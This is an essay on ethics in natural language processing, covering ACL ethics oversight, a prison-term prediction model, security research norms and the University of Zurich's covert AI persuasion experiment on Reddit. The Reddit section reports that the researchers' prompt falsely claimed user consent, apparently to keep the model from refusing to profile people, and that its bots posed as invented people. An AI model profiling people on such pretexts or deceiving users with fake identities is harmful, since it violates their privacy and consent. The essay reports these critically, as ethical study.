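# Ethical violations in natural language processing and the checkpoints meant to prevent them

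## Language technology projects and how ethics oversight reached them

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that builds systems to read, classify, translate and write human language. A spam filter classifies incoming mail and hides the junk. A voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa turns speech into text, identifies the request and composes a reply. Search engines and translation services also use NLP, though people seldom think of them as NLP. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, suggests that researchers have also tended to stop counting applications like these as NLP once they worked.

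Today's chatbots use large language models. Developers train such a model by having it predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and adjusting its internal numbers whenever it predicts badly. The finished model can continue almost any text plausibly and, with further training, answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Because one model can do many jobs, whereas older NLP systems mostly did one each, the choice of training text affects every product built on it.

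NLP researchers publish mainly at conferences. The best-known ones (ACL, NAACL, EACL and EMNLP) belong to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) describes as both a scientific and a professional society. Papers now reach these conferences through ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared peer-review system that runs in cycles through the year. The ACL's *2020Q4 Exec Meeting Minutes* (2020) record the decision to pilot it. Universities and hospitals have research ethics committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, which judge studies on people before the studies begin.

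### From a question to a running system

Writers divide projects into stages differently. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) lists four stages, while *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists six. The order hardly varies, as an invented project can show, in which a news site wants software that hides abusive comments.

Before anyone writes code, someone has to define the problem. For software that moderates comments, that means deciding what counts as abuse and whether the software should hide a comment by itself or pass it to a human moderator. Smith and colleagues observe that executives, product managers and lawyers may be more involved in this stage than in later ones. They advise teams to ask whether the system could hurt people even when it works as designed. The commenters whose posts it will hide have no say in these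 decisions unless someone invites them, though they have a great deal at stake.

Next the team collects text from the site's own archive or by scraping (automatically copying) other websites. This affects the writers, who wrote for other readers, not to train a program. Removing their names may not protect them, since conversation logs can keep traces that identify a person, as Catapang warns. The same paper notes that text from the web over-represents English and Western material. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that although the text may come from many sources, a small group typically sets the rules for collecting and selecting it without consulting anyone else.

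Annotators then read thousands of comments and label each one abusive or acceptable. They may be employees, students or crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks through an online platform. They have to read the abuse, and their judgments become the standard for the whole system. It is easy to forget that labels reflect someone's judgment, and the same is true of a plain transcript. *Practising responsibility* (Nissim, Patti and Savoldi, 2025) describes a university course in which one student typed up what the class was saying, and the teachers then asked whether the transcript belonged to the speakers, the typist, or the teachers who had ordered it. The class soon noticed that the typist had added line breaks and exclamation marks and made choices about spelling.

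Training the comment filter means adjusting it until its outputs match the annotators' labels. Training a large language model usually involves three phases, which Catapang lists as pretraining on general text, fine-tuning on curated or task-specific text, and alignment, where developers steer the model towards outputs they consider acceptable. A common method of alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. Annotators are therefore involved again at this stage, and their values and their employer's go into the model.

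To test the filter, the team runs it on comments it held back from training and counts the mistakes. Overall accuracy can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose 5% of comments are in a minority dialect, and the filter is right on 57% of those and 97% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 95%. *AI of the People* proposes that people agree at the start of development on the measures and thresholds that would justify using a system. A team that sets the threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that the system meets.

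The team may now publish a paper or release the data or the model. A release is hard to undo once other people have copies. Smith and colleagues recommend writing down which uses would be inappropriate and checking that the release respects the conditions on which the team got its data. For example, text that a site shared for research should not end up in a commercial product.

After deployment, the filter screens real people's comments. Moderators and readers use it, while commenters are mostly just subject to its decisions. In other applications, the people a system judges never use it, such as job applicants whose CVs a program ranks. The operator monitors the system for as long as it runs, because slang changes and people learn to get around filters. This involves keeping logs, comparing error rates across groups, and retraining or suspending the system when something goes wrong. Catapang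 believes most organisations invest heavily in release and too little in monitoring, which sounds right but isn't supported with figures.

The same four groups of people recur in these projects: the writers of the text, the annotators, the users, and the people the system judges. The ethics chairs of NAACL 2021, the ACL's North American conference, drew up a similar list and added the environment and social institutions. The four groups differ in how much they know about their involvement. Annotators know they are working for someone, and users generally know they are using a system. Writers often don't know that a project has their text, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved.

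### Why medicine's rules passed the field by

Medicine wrote its rules for experiments after the Nuremberg trials revealed Nazi experiments on people. Hovy and Spruit explain in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (2016) that, under those rules, a committee weighs the value of an experiment against the danger of exploiting its subjects, and approves or rejects it before work begins. But these committees deal mostly with experiments that involve people directly, so an NLP researcher using an existing collection of text was unlikely to raise concerns. Research on dialogue systems was one of the few exceptions.

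For a long time this seemed reasonable. The field worked on newswire, which had no strong link to any particular author, and on novels, which were often old. Both were already published, and annotating the grammar of a news report was unlikely to affect its writer. Social media changed this, because posts are written by living people whom the results can affect. Word choice and grammar can also reveal a writer's age, gender and background without the writer intending it, and by 2016 researchers had published many systems for predicting such traits from text.

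To show how little the field had discussed any of this, Hovy and Spruit searched the ACL Anthology, the archive of its papers, for words beginning with "ethic". They found three results, including a panel discussion and a book review. The search is a crude measure because a paper can discuss an ethical problem without using the word. Their own footnotes cite several papers on the position of crowdworkers.

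Those crowdworkers also cast doubt on the usual explanation, that NLP did not involve human subjects, because annotators had been part of the work all along. Fort (2014), in *Journée d'étude Éthique et TAL*, told colleagues that people who create large language resources are employers. The field was not in the habit of thinking that ethics rules might apply to annotators.

Fort, Adda and Cohen (2016), in *Éthique et traitement automatique des langues et de la parole*, doubted that NLP was special, since its closest neighbours (engineering, computing and linguistics) each had dozens of publications on ethics. They placed the burden of proof on anyone who thought NLP could do without ethics. They also pointed to incentives. Young researchers need many publications, which rewards the fastest route to a result, and powerful outsiders such as the police or the large internet companies can pull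 research towards what they want. This fits with Hovy and Spruit's account, because researchers had career reasons not to stop and think, and no committee required them to.

Sending everyone to the existing committees would not have been enough either. Bender notes in *Incorporating ethical considerations directly in to the peer review process* that the people a language system affects often fall outside the definition of a "human subject", and that much of the research happens outside federally funded American universities. Even at those universities, she adds, researchers often don't apply for review. Inria, France's national institute for computing research, was an early exception. In 2012 it created a committee with the power to forbid an experiment or the distribution of a piece of software.

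### From a study day in Paris to a code of ethics

Organised discussion began in French, at a study day on ethics that ATALA, the French society for NLP, held in Paris on 22 November 2014. About sixty people came. The talks covered personal data, shared language resources, and ways NLP could serve ethical ends, such as through tools that help people use data properly. Fort opened the day with what she called the taboo question, in the words of Michel Simard of the National Research Council Canada: what are these technologies for, and how far does a researcher's responsibility extend when the technologies make abuses possible?

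Workshops followed in 2015 and 2016, along with a special issue of the French journal *TAL*. A group that included ATALA had also drafted a charter on ethics and big data, hoping that funding agencies would use it to choose between projects. Fort and colleagues wrote that, over these two years, problems with data had drawn far more attention than problems with language processing itself. They also checked the ACL's existing documents and found some on harassment and whistleblowing, which in their view covered only the most basic parts of a code of conduct and none of the scientific questions.

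Hovy and Spruit's short position paper appeared at the ACL conference in Berlin in August 2016. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Societal Impact of NLP* credit it with raising awareness, particularly among English-speaking researchers. Hovy and Spruit deliberately set privacy aside because it is a problem for every data science, and focused on problems specific to language. They grouped these by the stage of a project at which they arise.

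Exclusion starts in the data. Any collection of text reflects the people who wrote it, and standard training methods assume that all future text will resemble the sample. The system then does worse for people who write differently. Two studies from 2015, which the paper cites, had found lower accuracy for young people and ethnic minorities. One remedy is to thin out the over-represented group before training. (To do that, a team has to know who wrote what, which may mean collecting or guessing exactly the personal traits that writers would rather keep to themselves.)

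Overgeneralisation starts in the model, when a system gives an answer even without good grounds for one. An email that gets the recipient's gender wrong is a small annoyance. But with suitable training data, a developer can use the same method to guess sexual orientation or religious belief just by changing what the system predicts. Hovy and Spruit recommend asking whether a false answer would be worse than no answer, and letting the system abstain when its confidence falls below some level.

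Problems of exposure come from what researchers choose to study. If paper after paper reports that a group's language is hard to process, readers may come to see the group as difficult or abnormal. Neglecting a language also does harm. In a random sample of Twitter posts from 2013, 11 of the 31 most frequent languages had no treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked up, which developers at the time needed to build basic tools. English had plenty of tools, so new ideas were easy to try in English, which produced more English tools.

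The paper's last category is dual use, where work done for a good purpose also serves a harmful one. Methods that detect fake reviews can also be used to generate them, and analysis of writing style can identify an anonymous political dissident as well as the origin of a historical text. Hovy and Spruit offered no technique for dealing with dual use. They thought an individual researcher could hardly solve the problem and that it needed a concerted effort by the whole community, which in 2016 had no body or procedure for organizing one.

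The field first got a place to discuss ethics. The first ACL workshop on the subject met in Valencia on 4 April 2017, with Hovy and Spruit among the organisers. The proceedings, the ACL's *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (2017), contain thirteen papers, on subjects that include gender as a research variable, dialect bias in YouTube's automatic captions and research protocols for health data from social media. Each of the four talks had a discussant from outside the speaker's area. A second workshop took place in New Orleans on 5 June 2018. The ACL's *Final Call for Papers* (2018) described technologies that now affected billions of people every day, yet the ACL's *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (2018) reports fewer submissions than the year before. The workshops showed real interest in ethics, but they had no hold over researchers who chose not to attend.

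The field got its first general code of ethics on 5 March 2020, when the ACL adopted the Code of Ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the general professional society for computing. The ACM had had a code since 1973, and the ACL took the 2018 version almost unchanged. Readers were to substitute "ACL member" for "ACM member", and the ACL reworded one section, 4.2. The new wording says that a violation is inconsistent with membership and that members who recognise a breach should consider reporting it, which may lead to "remedial action". Adopting an existing code was quick, but this one was written for computing at large and had nothing tailored to annotators or to text from social media. The resolution also did not assign anyone to check research against the code.

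Five days later, according to the conference's news page, EMNLP (2020) had an ethics policy in its call for papers. It was the first ACL conference to cite the code there. EMNLP's *Call for Papers* (2020) required authors to honour the code and to discuss any ethical issues their paper might raise openly in the text. The organisers reserved the right to reject a paper if its authors had violated the code or inadequately addressed legitimate concerns. Papers were due on 1 June, less than three months after the announcement, so much of the research was presumably already under way. The organisers were improvising too, and called in ethics chairs only after the reviewing process, according to the ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*.

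## What counts as an ethical violation

When people call a piece of research an ethical violation, they may mean that the researchers broke a rule, such as a clause of the code that the ACL adopted in 2020. They may also mean that the researchers wronged someone, for example by lying to a participant, whether or not a rule forbade it. Or they may mean that the work harmed someone, through the loss of money, health, privacy or an opportunity. Usually all three occur together, so one word is enough. When only some of them occur, people who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about whether anyone did anything wrong. Using "violation" only for broken rules and wronged people, and treating harm separately, is clearer because research can harm people without anyone being at fault and can also wrong them without leaving them worse off.

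### Three invented cases

Much of the disagreement comes from two families of ethical theory. A consequentialist judges an act by its results. A deontologist asks whether the act keeps to certain duties and respects people's rights, and may condemn it even if the results are good. In *Case Study* (2020), Prabhumoye, Boldt and colleagues apply deontology to language technology, and use racially biased hiring at a university to show the difference. The deontologist objects that it violates the right to equal treatment, while the consequentialist objects that it narrows the range of ideas in the university. (A real consequentialist would probably start with the applicants who didn't get jobs.)

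They rely on two principles. Under the generalisation principle, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, an act is wrong if the reasons for it would stop making sense in a world where everyone did it for the same reasons. For example, if everyone broke contracts whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe a contract, and there would be no point in signing one. The second principle, respect for autonomy, requires a person's informed consent to anything that would otherwise intrude on her right to run her own life. She has to know enough to understand what will happen and what is likely to follow, and make the decision herself.

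If a student copies a collection of recorded interviews licensed only to another laboratory, forgets about it, and deletes it a year later without using it, she has broken a rule but harmed nobody. A consequentialist has little to object to beyond the risk that someone might have stolen her laptop. One who judges general rules by their results, rather than single acts, may still want people to respect licences. A deontologist would say she wronged the laboratory even though it lost nothing. She could copy the interviews only because the laboratory trusted people to respect its licence, and if everyone copied data whenever it was convenient, laboratories would stop releasing it and there would be nothing to copy.

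Suppose a lonely man joins an online support group and spends a month exchanging messages with what he thinks is another patient but is actually a chatbot that researchers are testing on him, much as University of Zurich researchers did with users of the discussion site Reddit. He enjoys the conversations and never finds out. A deontologist would say the researchers wronged him because he didn't know what was happening and so never agreed to it. A consequentialist who counts only people's experiences would find no harm to him and could object only to the risk that he finds out or to the mistrust that would spread if such experiments became common. Another consequentialist might hold that people have an interest in not being fooled, even when they never learn of it, which would make the deception itself a harm.

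Finally, a translation agency buys a system whose developers trained it on text they had permission to use. The system works well, and the agency dismisses one of its translators with the notice and pay that the law requires. Losing her income harms her, but nobody has broken a rule. A consequentialist weighs her loss against the benefit of cheaper translation and could judge the dismissal right or wrong. A deontologist would struggle to name a duty that the agency failed in. The generalisation principle doesn't obviously help, since a world in which every agency did this would be bleak for translators but not contradictory. Prabhumoye and colleagues admit, though, that there is a lot of leeway in deciding which worlds are conceivable. If the agency had trained the system on her translations without asking her, the deontologist could identify a wrong, although her loss would be the same.

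All of these judgments are about people and organisations. Prabhumoye and colleagues sometimes write as if a system could be the wrongdoer, as when they imagine a question-answering system that hides its uncertainty because it expects the user to trust it. Their argument still holds if the wrongdoer is the company that deploys the system, because users would stop trusting the answers if every company hid its system's uncertainty.

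### A model that predicts prison terms

Real cases are less clear-cut. NLP researchers were divided over *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019), a paper published at EMNLP. A year later, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) used it as a test case in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, asking whether the conference should have published it, who should have decided, and on what basis.

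Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a description of a criminal case, how many months in prison the court will impose for each charge. They trained and tested it on 238,749 cases from the published records of China's Supreme People's Court, covering 157 kinds of charge. In their example, a man named Cui got into a fight in a bar and later bit a policeman at the station. The court gave him 12 months for creating disturbances and 12 for obstructing public affairs. The model processes the description separately for each charge and learns to give more weight to the parts relevant to that charge, so the bite should count mainly towards obstruction. To get a total, it takes the midpoint between the longest single term and the sum of all the terms, up to a limit of 240 months. If it predicted both of Cui's terms correctly, the total would be 18 months.

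About 40% of the model's predicted totals fell within 20% of the real sentence, and fewer than 9% were exactly right. One reason for the errors is that its only input is the prosecutors' accusation, which may leave out facts that matter to a judge, such as a recent earlier conviction.

The paper broke no conference rule. According to Leins and colleagues, the call for papers covered matters like anonymity, originality and the truth of the results, which left reviewers with no ethical standard to apply to the research itself. Chen and colleagues had even included a section on ethics. They warned about discrimination in old judgments and about judges relying too heavily on the system, and recommended using it only in a "Review Phase", as an anonymous check on a decision that a judge had already made. Leins and colleagues thought this missed the ethics of the data altogether. Tsarapatsanis and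 Aletras (2021), in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, then defended the work. (Both had earlier helped to build a model that predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights.)

The argument against such work has four premises, each in italics here and followed by the reply.

*Turning these judgments into a dataset wrongs the defendants.* Nobody told them about it, as far as the paper shows. Chen and colleagues removed first names but kept surnames and places, which could identify someone from a minority or a thinly populated area. If a court later overturned a conviction, the dataset would still imply guilt. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras reply that the records were already public, so the public database causes most of any intrusion. They also argue that open trials are an old safeguard against abuse of state power, and that researchers elsewhere haven't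 agreed to the strict privacy standards of the European Union and Australia. Finally, they say that harm to the defendants is practically impossible because a supreme court's judgments are final. This last point can't be right, because no country's highest court decides nearly 240,000 criminal cases, including bar fights. The court published the records of lower courts. (Leins and colleagues make the same mistake when they discuss appeals.) The rest of the reply is better, but it shows only that the added harm is probably small. A person can accept that strangers may attend his trial and still object when a software company trains a model on the record of it.

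Chen and colleagues raised the possibility that a model trained on past sentences will repeat the courts' prejudices, but they didn't measure it. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras answer that any unfairness happened in court and not in the making of a dataset. That is true, but a model can still pass the unfairness on to new defendants. In *LLMs on Trial* (2025), Hu, Xue and colleagues tested this with large language models. They changed one legally irrelevant fact at a time in real Chinese judgments, such as the defendant's sex, and compared the sentences the models proposed. Of 15 models, 14 showed statistically significant bias, often in directions that earlier studies had found in human judges, such as harsher sentences for people with rural household registration. More accurate models were also more biased, which makes sense if accuracy means imitating the courts. The models' proposed sentences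 were off by more than five years on average. The study supports the concern about Chen and colleagues' model only indirectly, because most of the models tested were small or medium-sized and none was built for sentencing.

One worry is that courts will use models that predict prison terms on real defendants. People often discuss worries like this as dual use, the last of Hovy and Spruit's categories. The standard example at the time was GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that could write news articles and therefore also propaganda. OpenAI released it in stages over nine months in 2019 while studying the risk. Leins and colleagues point out that the prison-term model is different because the worrying use is the one it was made for. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras thought the chance of harmful use in real cases was "almost completely theoretical", though they admitted they were not experts on China,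 and they put the burden of proof on the objectors.

The objectors can meet that burden. In April 2019, before Chen and colleagues' paper came out, Yuan (2019) reported in *AI-assisted sentencing speeds up cases in judicial system* that the high court of Hainan province had introduced a system that used NLP to standardise sentencing. An Oxford survey, *China* (2025), traces sentencing software in Chinese courts back to 2006 and describes several current tools that recommend sentences to judges and prosecutors. Neither source shows that any court used Chen and colleagues' model. But although Tsarapatsanis and Aletras described it as an algorithm designed by academics, four of the paper's five authors worked at Gridsum, a Beijing company, and the paper suggests where courts could use it.

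Leins and colleagues call it arguable that no algorithm should influence how long someone spends in prison, but they don't pursue the point. The obvious reply is that a judge can treat a prediction as advice. According to the *China* survey, a court platform in Jiangsu province warns when a sentence departs too far from the predicted one, which is close to what Chen and colleagues had in mind. China's official position is similar. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) quotes the country's top judge, Zhang Jun, as insisting that AI remain "assistive" and that only judges bear judicial responsibility.

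Advice can still be hard to ignore. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, studied "206", a system that recommends sentences in Shanghai, and found that prosecutors who saw its figure first had great difficulty departing from it. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors prepared with the system's help, compared with 65.6% of those prepared without it. These figures don't show whether the recommendations were better or the judges were deferring to the machine. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that the prosecution is using it. Wu and Lin think simple safeguards would help, such as having judges form a view before consulting the system. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, believe some problems would remain even with a model as capable as a human judge, because automation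 could concentrate power and make policymakers less accountable. They are writing mainly about countries like England, where judges make law as they decide cases, so their argument applies less directly to China. They also think that refusing to use NLP in law at all could be a moral failure, like withholding a new medical treatment, but they prefer tools for lawyers to automated judges.

A consequentialist can object to a sentencing model only if it is biased and courts use it, because an unused model affects no one's sentence. A deontologist who thinks defendants have a right to a human decision can object to its use even if it is perfectly fair. A deontologist concerned with consent can object as soon as the dataset exists.

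It still doesn't follow that a conference should have refused the paper. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras propose a presumption in favour of academic freedom, which only a clear and significant risk can overcome. They give a consequentialist reason, that free inquiry helps people find the truth, and a deontological one, that blocking research over what others may do with it fails to respect the researcher. But the defendants have rights too, and deontology alone doesn't settle whose rights take priority. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras also warn against "moralism", meaning judging research by values more demanding than the law and minimal norms such as not harming others. That charge doesn't apply here, because harm to others is what the critics fear. Leins and colleagues would require new datasets to come with a structured account of their origins and contents, but they don't call for a ban, and they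 doubt that the ACL should act as an ethical gatekeeper.

### Security research and the fear of misuse

Dual use is harder to avoid in research on the security of language models, where a paper that describes a weakness may help both people who want to fix it and people who want to exploit it. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers, published between 2019 and 2024, on such weaknesses and defences against them. They distinguish dual use, which means that a technology can serve both legitimate and illegitimate ends, from misuse, which means that a person uses a tool against its intended purpose.

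Of the 80 papers, 41 don't discuss ethics, 37% mention misuse, and none mentions dual use. No paper reports coordinated disclosure, which means telling a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it so that there is time for a fix. Security researchers regard this as normal good conduct. Some NLP researchers may have done it without mentioning it, and the practice doesn't always suit NLP. Many of the papers study older, downloadable models that may no longer be maintained, and fixing a flaw in a trained model can require expensive retraining where ordinary software would need a small patch. Lent and colleagues still recommend making a serious attempt at disclosure, ideally 60 to 90 days before publication.

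They also found that 36% of the papers came without usable code. Security researchers usually want code to accompany a public disclosure, even though withholding it might look cautious, because defenders have less time than attackers to rebuild a method from its description. Some authors who proposed defences wrote that nobody could misuse them, while others pointed out that attackers could study a defence to get round it. A few designed their experiments to avoid harm, by planting invented private records instead of exposing real ones, or by keeping their tests away from systems that people were using.

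A paper that an NLP reviewer considers normal might therefore look like a breach of professional norms to a security specialist. Knowing the norms does not always settle what to do. Lent and colleagues borrow a dilemma about a hiring tool whose users' data has leaked. Researchers could study the leaked data to find out whether the tool treats applicants unfairly. A consequentialist can justify this as a way to help future applicants, while a deontologist can object that it would violate the leaked users' right to privacy a second time.

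### What researchers worry about and what other people worry about

Authors often decide for themselves which problems to mention. Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, collected 1,580 ethics statements, the passages in which authors discuss the ethics of their own work, from 2022 and 2023 papers in the ACL's archive. Their program searched 8,048 papers and found statements by their headings in roughly a fifth. Among the 2023 statements, 67% contained a disclaimer, such as that the authors followed the ACL's code or saw no ethical problems. Only 40% listed any concerns, and 37% described steps the authors had taken; some statements did more than one of these. Over both years, more than a third raised no concern. The most common concerns were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxic output and environmental impact.

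Karamolegkou and colleagues then surveyed 200 people. Regular users of language technology and people who didn't use it made up 58.9%. The survey counted the other 41.1% as professionals, although only 8.6% of all respondents were experts and the rest were "advanced users". Both groups rated a list of concerns from 1 to 5, and they were about equally worried about bias, fairness and misinformation. Regular users and non-users worried slightly more about privacy, misuse and toxic output, and professionals worried more about the environment.

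Larger differences appeared when people could name their own concerns. About a quarter of the non-professionals mentioned unemployment, compared with very few professionals. (The paper reports 0.1% for professionals, which is impossible in a group of about 82, where one person makes up 1.2%.) Only 10 of the 1,580 ethics statements (about 0.6%) mentioned unemployment. Laypeople also brought up isolation, dependence on machines, the loss of human creativity and the concentration of power. The sample was small, most respondents were between 20 and 40, and nobody recorded where they lived. Comparing the survey with the ethics statements is also a little unfair, because respondents were considering a whole technology, while each statement covers one paper, and someone who has improved a grammar checker has no particular reason to discuss unemployment.

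Thousands of papers together may put translators out of work, even if each author truthfully reports having broken no rule and wronged nobody. Laypeople raised this concern, which anyone looking for violations one paper at a time will miss. Authors can also overlook people much closer to their work. Chen and colleagues discuss judges and future defendants in their ethics section but leave out the privacy of the people whose cases they had collected.

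Asking the public wouldn't settle what counts as a violation. Some respondents feared that language models would become conscious or turn hostile to humanity, but a widespread fear doesn't show that anyone has done wrong. Who should decide depends on the complaint. An organisation can say what its own rules are. Whether a system harms people is a question of evidence, and those who lose work or liberty because of it may have evidence that its developers lack. Only the person concerned can consent, so neither experts nor the public could have consented for the defendants in Chen and colleagues' dataset.

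## Research on people who did not agree to it

Consent is valid only if the person is told what the researchers will do, understands it, is free to refuse, and can drop out later without a penalty. Her freedom to refuse is doubtful if the people asking also mark her exams or decide whether she gets help.

Ethics rules do allow some research without consent. The main American rules are the Common Rule, a federal regulation covering studies on people that federal agencies carry out or pay for. Under it, an IRB can waive consent if all of the following are true:

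- The study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning that any harm or discomfort is no greater or likelier than in daily life or a routine examination.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- If the study uses private information that identifies people, it could not practicably use information that doesn't.
- The waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
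- Where appropriate, the researchers tell people about the study afterwards.

Researchers can't "practicably" ask for consent if a study uses the old records of 50,000 patients, many of whom have moved or died. Expecting people to say no doesn't make asking impracticable. The Common Rule exempts some harmless behavioural experiments on adults from most of its requirements, but an experiment that deceives people qualifies only if they agreed beforehand to be unaware or misled.

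The Common Rule doesn't govern the University of Zurich, but its conditions are a useful test of the Reddit experiment because the researchers defended the experiment on much the same grounds.

### Bots on r/changemyview

Reddit consists of thousands of forums, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. On r/changemyview, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". This makes the forum attractive to persuasion researchers, since people ask for counterarguments and leave a public record of which ones worked. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI-generated comments.

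From November 2024 to March 2025, a team with links to the University of Zurich posted replies there that large language models had written, using accounts that looked like ordinary people's. The researchers have stayed anonymous, but they described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* A model first filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The software then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

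- **Generic:** the models saw only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalised:** they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a second model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned:** the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past, so that it would pick up the forum's style.

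In each condition the software generated 16 candidate replies, and another model picked one through a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment before it was posted to check that it wasn't harmful or unethical.

The instructions for guessing people's attributes appear in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. They told the model to act as an expert investigator and look for clues such as regional slang or mentions of a first job. They also stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. The users had done neither. The most likely reason for the false statement is that models sometimes refuse to profile people, and a claim of consent makes them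 less likely to refuse. Whoever wrote it evidently knew that the profiling needed consent to be acceptable.

In many of the comments, the writer claimed a particular identity or experience. The forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team (2025), listed examples in *META*, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient treated badly by a foreign hospital. One account described being abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. Another, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, supported an argument about men and women by claiming to work at a domestic violence shelter.

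Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. They found that 42.9% claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience. A language model labelled the comments, and they found no systematic errors in a sample of 100. The Zurich researchers wrote none of the comments themselves, so all of these identities were invented.

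The extended abstract gives the share of comments that earned a delta. The confidence intervals show the range of rates that fit the data reasonably well.

| Who or what wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Models, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Models, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

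The gap between models and people is large, but the comparison is rougher than it looks in the table. The team commented on 1,061 posts and discarded those that later disappeared, which left 478. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is about one delta for every 13 comments, a lower rate than in any of the three conditions but still well above the human rate. A delta also records only what someone was willing to say on the forum that day, and the team didn't check whether the change of mind lasted.

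Personalising replies was the most intrusive part of the experiment, but personalised replies did only 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The researchers couldn't have known this in advance.

The researchers also reported that no user suspected AI, and warned that bots could blend seamlessly into online communities. But *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the team began with 34 accounts and that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. So even if the bots fooled users, Reddit stopped most of the accounts, whatever its reason.

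### Advice that bound nobody

The plan had gone to the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. It was the only one of a larger project's four studies that involved AI bots, and the committee considered it "exceptionally challenging". A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers informed nobody until the experiment was over and knowingly broke the forum's rules.

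They could do this because the committee's opinions were recommendations with no legal force. Yet the extended abstract states that the university's ethics committee approved the study, and the team gave the moderators an approval number. Most readers would take this to mean that a committee had examined the experiment and could have stopped it.

The committee also probably never saw the experiment in its final form. According to the CMV Mod Team, the committee had authorised "values based arguments", and the researchers later switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting it. The researchers had mentioned a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before it has worked out the details of every study. The moderators thought this invited abuse. The provision may suit a project whose later studies depend on earlier ones, but only if the researchers must return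 to the committee once they have settled those details.

The team told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, which formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter review, including contact with online communities before future experiments. The university said it had no legal power to prevent publication. It also said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal.

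On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the study. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using their data. One of the researchers wrote to a Zurich colleague, Giovanni Spitale, that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

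It was still unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the study only afterwards, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. This is hard to reconcile with the warning, unless the lead researcher and the principal investigator were different people. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling, but first had to determine whether to investigate the university or individuals.

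The experiment's comments remained available after the paper was dropped, and Jaidka and Ahmed published an analysis of them in 2026. They considered their work exempt from committee review because it dealt with public, machine-written text. Losing a publication probably gives researchers a reason not to try this again, as the moderators had wanted. Dropping the paper also meant that the persuasion figures never went through peer review, which The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) calls a shame in itself.

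### Was the deception justified?

The researchers first defend the experiment by arguing that its question is important. If malicious groups can use language models to sway opinion, people need to know how well it works. The critics mostly accept this, and Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception in research. The moderators replied that the experiment taught nothing new. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas, similarly told The Atlantic that laboratory experiments had already found AI to be more persuasive than most people.

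But the researchers were making a narrower claim, that paid volunteers who know someone is studying them may not behave like people in ordinary life. Later evidence supports them on this. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One of these argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Over eight weeks it shifted opinion by about 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. The setting clearly matters, although here the realistic version made AI look less dangerous. (A personal chatbot is also quite different from a stranger on a forum where people come to have their views challenged.)

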